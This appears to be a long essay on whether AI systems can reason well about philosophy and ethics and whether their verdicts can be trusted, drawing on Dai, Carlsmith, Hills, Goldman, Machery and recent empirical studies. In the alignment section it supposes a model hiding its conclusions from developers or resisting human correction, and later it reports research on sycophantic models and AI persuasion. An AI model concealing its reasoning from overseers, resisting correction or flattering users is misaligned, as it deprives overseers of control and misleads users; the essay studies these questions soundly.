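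Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful because people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Many readers can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good, though few could have written his books. He therefore proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and that developers use the grades to train systems somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. If several different systems trained this way came to agree on a question, that would be evidence that their answer was true.

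The first step looks feasible, especially if Cooper and colleagues are right that people can evaluate arguments more easily than conclusions. The later steps are much less secure. If human graders slightly overrate confident writing, the first AI graders could learn this preference and pass it on, and each new generation would write more confidently than the last. The systems might then agree with one another because they had inherited the same mistake. In another episode of Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse also doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

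Dai objects that human evaluations aren't safe when a system much more capable than people is optimizing for high scores on them. If it can produce millions of arguments, it may find some that get high ratings by exploiting the raters' weaknesses. He also thinks that attempts to use AI to help people supervise more capable AI have been disappointing so far, and that this approach is especially hard to apply to philosophy.

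Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they couldn't, he thinks AI systems would probably come closer to the right answers than people do. He doesn't say when this would happen, so his estimate is compatible with Dai's argument. AI systems might eventually become excellent philosophers, but only after people had relied on worse ones for irreversible decisions. Dai is puzzled that philosophers who publish estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI still give figures of around 10 percent. He thinks the difficulty of philosophy is a reason for a higher number.

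### Confident values and philosophical doubt

Dai has a further worry about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Training a system to be sure that it should serve human values could make it worse at philosophy. He reasons as follows:

1. Philosophers have not settled what values are or whether there are objective moral truths, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about this.
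2. On some views that deserve to be taken seriously, an AI system should not always serve human values. If there are objective moral truths, for example, it should perhaps follow them where they conflict with what people want.
3. A system that gives these views some weight can't be certain that serving people is right.
4. Training that rewards this certainty therefore discourages good reasoning about values.

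He describes several possible results. The system might become convinced that there are no objective moral truths, since that view fits most easily with its training. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might conclude that it shouldn't be so certain and hide this conclusion from its developers.

One reply to Dai is that the work could be divided among different systems. Some could do philosophical research without any stake in the outcome, others could use that research to plan on people's behalf, and others could be tools that simply follow instructions. This would ease the conflict, though the planning systems would still have to decide which philosophical findings to act on.

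A simpler reply is that someone can act reliably without being certain. A judge may doubt that a law is just and still apply it, because she thinks judges shouldn't replace laws with their own opinions. An AI system could similarly accept human control partly because its own moral conclusions might be wrong. Dai's partial answer is that people are bad at philosophy too, so a system that knew it was more competent would find it hard to justify accepting their corrections on very important matters. But a system whose competence nobody can yet confirm has less reason to be sure that it is more competent.

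The conflict is therefore real if training rewards certainty, but much weaker if training rewards reliable behaviour and leaves room for doubt. Dai assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs can affect what it does, and says he is still unsure how much weight to give the argument.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith shares part of Dai's concern but thinks the problem is more manageable. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and says he speaks only for himself. He focuses on how philosophers work out whether concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles, and revise either until the two fit together. AI systems face a similar task when they meet situations unlike those in their training.

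Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He doesn't call it "correct" philosophy because some questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, may have no objectively correct answer. There may be several consistent ways to extend people's existing moral views to this case, and people may still care which one an AI system follows, because one of them is in some sense theirs. Teaching a system to follow that one may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it chemistry.

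Asking people what they would want won't always solve the problem, and Carlsmith uses manipulation to show why. People care a great deal about not being manipulated, but they don't have a clear idea of where acceptable influence ends. A very capable AI system could predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser can, so it would constantly face new versions of this question. Sometimes the situation would be too complicated for a person to understand, or there would be no time to ask. The system might also foresee that a person would answer yes to one wording of the question and no to another. By choosing a wording, it would then influence the person before learning what influence they accept.

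Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects advanced systems to acquire the capability eventually, since a system that surpassed people at everything would also know how people would extend their concepts. But it might not act on this knowledge, so he thinks disposition is the bigger problem. He adds that it also matters when systems acquire the capability, because people may need good philosophy from earlier, weaker systems.

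Carlsmith also rejects several stronger claims about philosophy and alignment. One is that people must build an AI system they could trust to rule the universe, with values that are exactly right. He would rather build systems that follow instructions, don't turn against people, and help civilisation deal with later problems. Another is that an AI system's concepts must hold up under unlimited pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a system told to make as many paperclips as possible would end up making borderline objects that people wouldn't call paperclips. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure a system actually puts on it, and that a system can be honest without trying to be as honest as possible.

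Carlsmith also argues that people don't have to answer the great philosophical questions now, or even know what procedure would answer them. People have always had to decide what to do next without knowing where it would eventually lead. Many philosophical mistakes do limited harm, and it doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives.

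Carlsmith therefore suggests first building systems that reliably avoid such obvious wrongs, and then using them to help with subtler philosophical problems. In the meantime, researchers can collect examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, especially by people facing real decisions, and have experts evaluate what AI systems write. They can also let systems reflect on their principles in a controlled setting and see where this leads. He concedes that philosophy, and ethics in particular, may be harder to evaluate than other work of this kind. Moral philosophers don't get the feedback that forecasters get when they practise on short-term predictions and learn whether they were right.

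### Where Carlsmith and Dai part

Dai and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how much people must understand beforehand. Dai calls it "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI without either understanding how philosophy works or having AI systems that can reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. He thinks this holds even if the systems accept correction from people. Carlsmith thinks people can start with systems that are safe in more obvious ways and improve their philosophy later.

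Carlsmith and Dai also disagree about how capable AI systems will be at philosophy. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Dai says that AI systems may not learn every important part of human philosophy in time, even if they look competent, and that by the time people notice, it could be too late to stop. He later added that there is a narrow way out if the AI systems themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and see why this calls for a pause.

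Dai also asks whose philosophy AI systems should learn. People disagree so much that many of their philosophical views must be wrong. Developers could teach the systems their own tradition, which would impose it on everyone else, or try to reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, including the mistakes. Dai finds neither option acceptable. Carlsmith treats this as a version of the broader question of whom an AI system should serve, and deliberately leaves it open. That is reasonable in an essay about how to build such systems, but developers will have to choose.

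Carlsmith's order of work is sensible when people can put off the hard questions, because it gives them time, and systems good at checkable tasks may help them evaluate philosophy better. But he worries that questions about manipulation can't be put off, because the systems that help with this research will already be talking to people and could influence them. At least for manipulation, then, AI systems may need good philosophical judgment before anyone has worked out how to train or test it.

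## Whether philosophical answers can be taken on trust

Even if developers overcame all these difficulties and built a system with excellent philosophical judgment, some philosophers would still think it a mistake to take its answers on trust. Most people happily accept an accountant's word about the tax code without learning the reasons behind it. Accepting someone's word about right and wrong seems more questionable, even if that person is just as reliable.

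### Knowing what is right and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential explanation of this difference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

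Hills takes moral understanding to consist of the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Eleanor can't explain her new belief, or work out whether it extends to eggs or leather without asking her friend about each. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", rather than someone who merely has access to one. Hills also thinks that if Eleanor now refuses a steak, her refusal lacks moral worth, because she is acting on her friend's word and not on the reasons that make eating meat wrong.

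Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers other possible objections to relying on moral testimony: that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, that testimony can't pass it on, and that relying on testimony damages a person's character. But her argument from understanding is especially relevant to AI because it doesn't depend on doubt about the adviser. A more accurate system would give Eleanor more true beliefs but no more understanding.

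The part about virtue doesn't obviously apply outside ethics, since nobody is a worse person for taking a logician's word about a proof. But someone who asks whether people have free will usually wants to understand the answer too. Someone told only "yes" by a perfectly reliable adviser would still not know what kind of freedom people have, or what is wrong with the arguments against it.

Defenders of moral deference reply that understanding isn't the only thing that matters. In the blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge, not understanding, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal rather than bad. This seems right when other people's interests are at stake. If someone must decide tonight whether to continue a parent's medical treatment and knows a wiser person, they shouldn't ignore that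 person's advice to reach a worse decision that they understand better.

Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* disputes Hills's account of understanding. Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. This view brings understanding closer to knowledge, but Eleanor may still lack the ability, because she relies on her friend to tell right from wrong for her.

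An adviser can also give reasons as well as verdicts. Kenneth Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that testimony can pass on understanding when the speaker and listener work together, and that only deferential testimony is a problem. Eleanor's friend could describe how farmers raise the animals and ask whether Eleanor would accept the same treatment of a dog. Eleanor could then judge the comparison for herself. This is a good answer to Hills, but Eleanor would no longer be taking the conclusion on trust. Hills's argument is therefore an objection to handing over verdicts, and it doesn't rule out an AI system that helps people think.

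### Answers from something that has not lived

Weinberg raises a related doubt about Pensatura in his introduction to Clay's post, where he questions the project's "answer-based conception of philosophy" and worries about a drive towards "philosophical efficiency". Clay himself wants more than verdicts, since he asks for an account that addresses serious alternatives and claims no more than its grounds support. The value of efficiency depends on who is asking. The AI laboratory in Clay's example may need an answer quickly, but a student wondering about free will might lose most of what they wanted if somebody did the thinking for them.

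Laas adds that philosophers have always created problems as well as solved them, as Socrates did when he bothered people in the marketplace to make them doubt what they thought they knew. Laas also thinks that who gives an answer can affect how convincing it is. If ChatGPT writes that the meaning of life is pleasure, it is producing words from patterns in its training data, whereas Epicurus would be drawing on his experience as a creature who, like the reader, had a body and was going to die. This likeness gives the reader some hope that his answer will help them live happily too.

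This is a reason to want evidence from human lives, which a language model can partly supply by reporting what many people have written about theirs. Readers then need to know whose experience is being reported, so an answer that combines many people's accounts into one confident paragraph leaves out useful information. Laas's point also applies only to some questions. For example, experience of looking for work has no bearing on whether Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

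Drawing on the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, Laas also links understanding to responsibility. If nobody understands how a cancer drug discovered by AI works, there is nobody to turn to when something goes wrong. An institution that acts on a philosophical verdict it can't explain would be in a similar position. Deference may sometimes be acceptable for a person in a hurry, but it is a poor basis for policies that officials have to defend to the people affected.

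### Choosing an adviser without being an expert

Anyone who does rely on an adviser has to choose one, often without being able to judge the subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses how a novice could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
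- assessments of the experts by people qualified to make them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman also distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". An expert in the strong sense has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can reach true answers to new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and arguments, and what prominent people in the field think of them. A language model could be an expert on free will in the weak sense, but it would have to be an expert in the strong sense for people to reasonably take its verdict on trust.

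Arguments help novices more in philosophy than in many other subjects. Goldman points out that much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning outsiders can't tell whether it is true. A physicist's argument may depend on measurements that the listener can't check, but anyone can judge Socrates's case of the borrowed weapon. When novices can't assess the arguments, Goldman suggests seeing whether one expert can answer every objection while the other can't. He adds that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because coached witnesses can give them too. Language models produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, so their ability to reply is weak evidence of expertise.

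A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose one adviser accepts 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. It is twice as likely to accept a claim if the claim is true, so its acceptance should raise someone's confidence from 50 percent to about 67 percent. If a second, equally accurate adviser independently accepts the claim, confidence should rise to 80 percent. But suppose the second adviser has a 90 percent chance of repeating any claim the first accepts, whether or not the claim is true. Goldman calls this a "non-discriminating reflector", and its agreement should leave confidence at 67 percent. Two runs of the same model may come close to this, and so may two models that learned from much the same texts.

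Human experts often disagree on conceptual questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice on medical ethics from one ethicist's judgments. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what the ethicist who trained it would say.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman assumes that they go to people who have mastered a field's basic methods and facts, but philosophers agree on fewer of these than chemists do. An examination, or philosophers' blind ratings of an AI system's essays, could show that the system argues well without showing that its conclusions are true.

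Information about an adviser's interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a study which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system's developer profits if users enjoy talking to it, though the system itself earns no fee. A novice can know about this incentive without being able to tell whether it has distorted a particular answer.

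Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of all. To show how a novice could check one, he uses the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people can't tell now whether the prediction is correct, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether the eclipse happens. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that others don't. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see whether a mechanic's repair worked.

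Nobody can check the answer to a conceptual question by observation. If an AI system does badly on related tasks, such as reporting philosophers' positions accurately or spotting invalid arguments, that is a good reason to distrust it, but doing well on them doesn't show that its verdicts are right. AI systems are at no special disadvantage here, because human philosophers' verdicts can't be checked by observation either, and people have never had a good way to identify a philosopher whose conclusions they could accept unexamined.

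### Persuasive arguments

If people can't check an adviser's record, they have to rely more on its arguments, and a persuasive argument may be a bad one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

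The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved participants another 4.6 points beyond that. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked to professional fundraisers.

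The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

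When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers had also told the systems to persuade, which an adviser doesn't have to do, and the topics were policies, not conceptual questions. Still, someone who asks about free will and receives twelve considerations for one side could easily be swayed by their number, and would find it even harder than on a policy question to notice that several are bad.

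### Highly rated moral advice

People also think highly of AI systems' moral advice. In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas without being told who wrote it. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain some of the difference.

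The ratings measure how good the advice seemed to the raters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that people reading quickly may not appreciate an answer Appiah thought about for a long time. The ratings are good evidence that people would welcome such advice, but much weaker evidence that they should follow it.

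Using better-informed raters helps a little. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared Appiah with the older GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas, and its raters included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the effect of style. When raters chose between the two answers without knowing their sources, they preferred GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, so the result is compatible with a clear preference either way. The researchers measured quality by how useful people found the advice, and although an expert may judge usefulness better than a layperson, people can find advice useful without it being right.

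The same researchers showed that trust can change while the advice stays the same. Before seeing any advice, 72.6 percent of participants' choices favoured a human expert over an AI system. The share was 53.2 percent among participants who saw both answers with their sources labelled, and 46.3 percent among those who saw them without labels. Reading the advice gave people some reason to change their minds, but removing the labels didn't improve the advice.

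### Advice that agrees with the person asking

An adviser that adapts its views to the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, can seem wise to people who disagree with each other. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that most tests of sycophancy use questions with known answers, where it is easy to see that a model has abandoned a correct answer. On moral questions, researchers have to look for changes that depend on who is asking.

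*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent judgements of online forum posts with their replies to the user. The replies shifted towards agreeing or taking no position. For example, a model that partly disagreed with an opinion might endorse it completely when answering the person who held it. The user had given no new argument, so the shift is hard to excuse as open-mindedness.

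Changing a verdict after hearing an argument can be reasonable. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to give their positions on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm, using a seven-point scale. They then showed each model an argument for a different position. When that position was at most two points away, the models moved between 30 and 50 percent of the way towards it on average, but when it was four or more points away they moved only 7 to 24 percent. The pattern didn't hold for factual questions. So a user who nudges the models towards a nearby moral view is likely to shift their answers somewhat, though the models don't agree with just anything.

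Wang and Koch also found that models gave the same view different weight depending on whether it was attributed to the user, another AI system or the model's own earlier answer. This is more worrying, since the attribution can change a model's verdict without improving the case for it.

Sycophancy is a particular problem for advice because of how it affects users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair conflicts and more convinced that they were in the right. *SWAY* (2026) cites findings that sycophancy makes people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. Someone who consults a sycophantic system about a quarrel may keep the view they started with and mistake the system's agreement for independent support.

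### A promise to the dead

Suppose Maria promised her dying father that she would never sell his house. Three years later she needs the money for her daughter's medical treatment, and she asks an AI system whether the promise still binds her.

The system could reply that it doesn't. Even if that is correct, Maria can't check it. When her brother objects, she can only tell him that the AI said so, and she won't know what to think about another promise she made to somebody who has died.

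A more useful answer could start with the idea that a promise lapses when there is nobody left to keep it to. It could then give Maria the example of a man who promises a dying friend that he will scatter her ashes at sea. He can keep this promise only after she has died, so if death ended all promises, this one could never bind him. Maria will probably think it does bind him. If so, she has a counterexample to the idea that death is enough to release her from her own promise, and she has judged it herself.

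The system could next explain that the answer depends partly on why promises bind. If breaking one is wrong only because it disappoints somebody, that reason doesn't apply to her promise, because her father can't be disappointed now. But she would then need another explanation of why the man should scatter the ashes. If a promise gives the other person a claim, her father's claim may have survived his death, and he can no longer release her from it. The system should say that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead. It should add that a promise can bind and still be outweighed, as when someone misses a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital.

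Only Maria knows some of what matters. If her father wanted the house kept so the family would always have something to fall back on, paying for his granddaughter's treatment may be close to what he was asking for, but it isn't if he wanted the house itself to stay in the family.

Advice like this can still mislead Maria by omitting something important. Her brother may have given up his share of the inheritance because she made the promise, and she could accept every step of the answer without noticing the omission. She can reduce this risk by asking for the best case for keeping the house, and by having her brother describe the situation himself in a new conversation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar method, in which researchers change the user's stance and keep the task the same. If the system tells Maria that she may sell and her brother that she may not, they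 should disregard both verdicts and compare the reasons it gave each.

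## What would count as competence in analysing a concept

Nobody can check an AI system's verdict on what Maria owes her dead father, but it may be possible to test the skills that a good answer draws on. One of them is knowing how a concept such as promising applies to particular cases. There are at least five standards for judging whether a system is good at this:

- it sorts cases as ordinary speakers do;
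- it agrees with trained philosophers;
- it finds principles that fit its judgments about cases, and the fit is stable;
- it improves a concept for some purpose;
- it produces distinctions or counterexamples that experts accept and had not thought of.

A system could meet one of these standards and fail another, as the concept of lying shows. On a traditional definition, people lie if they state something they believe to be false and intend their listener to believe it. Three cases are useful for testing this definition:

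- Ann wants to mislead a debt collector, so she tells him that her brother is at the library. She thinks he is at home, but he really is at the library.
- Ben's boss asks whether he has finished a report. Ben replies that he was at his desk all weekend. This is true, but he spent the weekend playing games.
- Carl tells a court that he was never in the shop, although he knows that everyone present has just watched a film of him there. He doesn't expect anyone to believe him.

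According to the traditional definition, Ann lied but Ben and Carl did not.

### Ordinary speakers

Wiegmann and Meibauer (2019) report in *The folk concept of lying* that, on a common view, a good definition of lying captures how people use and understand the concept. Machery (2018) defends a general version of this approach in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. He thinks concepts are psychological, so analysing them often requires experiments.

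Most philosophers would say that Ben misled his boss without lying. But Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021) argue in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* that a definition meant to fit ordinary language has to be checked against ordinary people's judgments. They gave 400 people 14 stories in which a speaker implies something, and found evidence that the traditional definition of lying may be too narrow for the ordinary concept. So a system that firmly denied that Ben lied could be disagreeing with many people who aren't philosophers.

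It can be hard to find out what ordinary speakers think. Some experiments suggest that most people wouldn't call Ann's true statement a lie, while others suggest that a lie doesn't have to be false. Researchers disagree about whether participants in the latter experiments were giving their own view or adopting the speaker's.

People also make mistakes with concepts they have. Kölbel's *Varieties of Conceptual Analysis* (2021) therefore gives most weight to how people classify things under favourable conditions. A system that copied every majority verdict would copy verdicts that people gave because they were biased or had misread the story.

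### Trained philosophers

People defer to experts on some concepts. In Kölbel's example, somebody who knows little about arthritis still uses the same concept as doctors, and the doctors' classifications determine what counts as arthritis. If philosophers had similar authority over what counts as lying, an AI system should agree with them.

People can judge whether somebody lied without consulting a philosopher, but philosophers might still be better at judging difficult cases, as surgeons are better at reading scans. Machery rejects this "expertise defence" and cites a small but growing body of evidence that irrelevant factors influence philosophers' judgments too.

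Philosophers also disagree with one another. According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, they widely accept that lying requires asserting something one doesn't believe. They dispute whether the statement also has to be expressed in a particular way, whether it has to be false, and whether the speaker has to intend to deceive. Whether Ann and Carl lied depends on the last two questions, so philosophers have no single verdict on these cases for a system to match.

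### Reflective equilibrium

A system could instead aim for reflective equilibrium, the fit between principles and judgments that Carlsmith describes. Nelson Goodman proposed the method for justifying logical rules, and John Rawls applied it to morality and politics.

Suppose a system starts with the traditional definition of lying but judges that Carl lied. It could remove the requirement that the speaker intends to deceive. Then an actor who says on stage that he has killed the king would be lying, since he says something he believes to be false. The system could exclude the actor by requiring an assertion, because he only pretends to assert this. The new definition, asserting what you believe to be false, covers Ann and Carl but not Ben.

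Another system might define a lie as any communication meant to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. On this definition, Ann and Ben lied but Carl did not. Both systems could apply their definitions consistently and explain their verdicts, so consistency alone doesn't show which analysis is better.

A system can also easily achieve stability by giving up every inconvenient judgment, though giving one up is sometimes right. Deutsch, in *Conceptual analysis without concepts*, agrees with Brian Weatherson that we should sometimes give up even the strongest and most widely shared intuitions for a good overall analysis. So a system that disagrees with nearly everyone about a case may have made a discovery or a mistake, and only its reasons can help show which.

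Kölbel points out that repeated revision also gradually changes people's concepts. Someone who begins by describing what "lying" means may end up with a slightly different concept that they prefer.

### Lying, redefined for AI

AI researchers have deliberately changed the concept of lying because it is disputed whether language models have beliefs or intentions. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement selected and optimised to benefit the speaker, with little or no optimisation for truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) stays closer to the traditional definition. It counts a model's statement as a lie if the statement conflicts with the model's beliefs and the model intends the listener to accept it. It treats consistent answers as evidence of belief.

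Suppose a company trains a chatbot to sell as many mattresses as possible. The chatbot says that a mattress will last thirty years, which is false, but it answers inconsistently when the question is put in other ways. It has lied by the definition in *Truthful AI*, but not by the one in *The MASK Benchmark*, because it has no settled belief to contradict. The verdicts are reversed for Ann, who has lied only by the definition in *The MASK Benchmark*, because her statement is true but conflicts with her belief.

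The choice between these definitions depends on what they are for. A regulator who wants to hold companies responsible for false sales claims may prefer a definition that doesn't mention belief. Researchers who want to separate dishonesty from ignorance need a definition that includes belief. For misleading truths like Ben's, *Truthful AI* suggests follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would call the statement misleading.

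A definition made for a purpose can still serve it badly. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) considers questions to which a model knows the answer and defines the probability of lying as:

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

Read literally, this formula counts every response except a true answer as a lie, including a refusal or gibberish. The paper's experiments partly avoid this problem by using a graded score that gives a convincing lie 9 points and gibberish 3.

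A proposed definition can also change the subject, as P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap. A definition of lying designed for regulating chatbots may not help someone who wonders whether they lied to their sister.

### Counterexamples that experts had not thought of

Gettier's ten-coins counterexample became famous because other philosophers accepted it and most had not thought of anything like it. A system that regularly produced such counterexamples would have a skill that philosophers value highly.

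Suppose a system offers this objection to the traditional definition of lying. A press officer is told nothing about a chemical spill, avoids finding out more, and announces that the water is safe. He doesn't believe his statement is false, so he isn't lying by that definition, but many people would call him a liar.

An expert might accept the objection but would not find it new, because Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* famously describes speakers who don't care about the truth. A language model may have been trained on thousands of papers about lying, so it is hard to tell whether it has invented a case or reproduced one. A system might also produce one excellent counterexample among hundreds of bad ones, or fail to classify simple cases reliably. And this standard relies on experts' judgments about unusual cases, which some philosophers think nobody should trust.

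### Machery's case against unusual cases

Machery's main argument, as he presents it in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, has five steps:

1. Unreliable judgments are a very poor basis for belief.
2. Most of the philosophical cases that researchers have tested elicit unreliable judgments.
3. Most other philosophical cases are probably similar.
4. If most judgments of a certain kind are probably unreliable, people should suspend judgment on matters of that kind, except where they know that a judgment is an exception.
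5. Philosophers should therefore suspend judgment about philosophical cases, apart from known exceptions.

The evidence for the second step is that people's verdicts vary with their background and with how, and in what order, researchers present the cases. These effects are rarely very large, but Machery thinks they can combine to make an important difference.

He thinks philosophical cases have features that interfere with normally reliable abilities, though he doesn't doubt people's everyday judgments about knowledge or right and wrong. The cases are often unusual, they mix important details with superficial ones, and they separate things that normally go together. In Ann's case, for example, something a speaker believes to be false turns out to be true.

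Machery also offers a dilemma. Suppose one group of people says that Ben lied and another says he did not. If they really disagree, neither group is in a better position to judge, so both should suspend judgment. If they use the word "lying" for different concepts, philosophers have no good reason to study only their own, and should first find out which concept serves their aims. Either way, he concludes, philosophers should stop relying on such cases.

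Machery's critics attack different parts of this reasoning. Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, argues that once the premises of the main argument are made precise, they are either self-defeating or unjustified. Symons (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy Within its Proper Bounds*, thinks philosophers can learn good habits from the experiments, but that Machery overstates what the results mean for philosophy. *The Reliability of Case Judgments* defends the use of cases by comparing concepts such as knowledge and justice to concepts of natural kinds, such as gold. People can think about gold while misjudging some samples, because there is a real substance to learn more about. This comparison is less helpful for lying, which may have no hidden nature to discover.

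*Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* questions why philosophical judgments should be so much worse than ordinary ones if, as Machery thinks, both come from the same abilities. His answer depends on features of philosophical cases that interfere with judgment, such as separating things that normally go together. But he says that Gettier's cases do this and that different groups of people still seem to agree about them. So separating such things doesn't always make verdicts vary between groups.

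Machery has a good argument against trusting a verdict merely because it seems obvious, but a weaker one against using unusual cases at all. His reasoning still matters for testing AI, because a system trained to match people's verdicts on unusual cases could learn their mistakes as well as their insights, and a perfect score would only show that it was as unreliable as they are. But if a system changes its verdict about Ann merely because Ben's case came first, it has made a mistake whichever verdict is correct.

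### Testing only where people agree

One reply is that a definition only has to fit the cases people agree on. Nearly everyone would say that a man is lying if he has eaten the last biscuit and tells his wife he hasn't, and that someone who gives the wrong train time by mistake is not lying. A system that gets many such cases wrong has not understood how people use the word "lie".

The reply works for finding incompetent systems but not for choosing between competent ones. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains that rival philosophical theories tend to give the same answers about everyday cases, so philosophers need strange cases to tell them apart. The two definitions reached through reflective equilibrium give the same answer about the biscuit but different answers about Carl.

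Disputed cases can also be ordinary. People mislead one another with true statements every day. A good adviser could tell Ben that he misled his boss, that people disagree about whether this was lying, and that his boss will probably be angry either way.

There may be no existing verdict to find in a very strange case. Kölbel says it is unclear whether people who judge such cases are using a concept they already have or extending it. If they are extending it, a system's answer is partly a proposal and should be judged by whether the extended concept would be useful.

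### GPT-4 on planets and women

An early experiment tested a more limited ability, applying someone else's definition. Allen, in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, follows the philosopher Jennifer Nado, who thinks conceptual engineers should design procedures for deciding whether something belongs to a category. In October 2023, Allen used two prompts to turn written definitions into such procedures for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to follow.

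The first prompt gave the model a definition and a short description of an item, and told it to argue from the definition alone that the item fitted the concept. The second prompt gave the model this argument and asked for a verdict of "positive" or "negative". The model had to answer "negative" if it did not have enough information.

Allen tested three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". For each concept, he took 50 items that the public database Wikidata listed as examples and 50 that it did not, with descriptions from Wikipedia. GPT-4 disagreed with Wikidata on two to four items per hundred, and every disagreement counted as an error. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.92 and 0.96.

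GPT-4's written arguments exposed some faults in the data. Wikidata listed one object as a planet although its description called it a brown dwarf, which is too large to be a planet and too small to be an ordinary star. GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions. GPT-4 also pointed out that the International Astronomical Union's final 2006 definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, which is a fault if the definition is meant to cover planets of other stars.

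But only eight planets orbit the Sun, so most of the 50 planets in the sample presumably orbit other stars. GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 under the final definition, so it seems to have accepted dozens that the definition, read literally, excludes. This raised its score because Wikidata lists them as planets.

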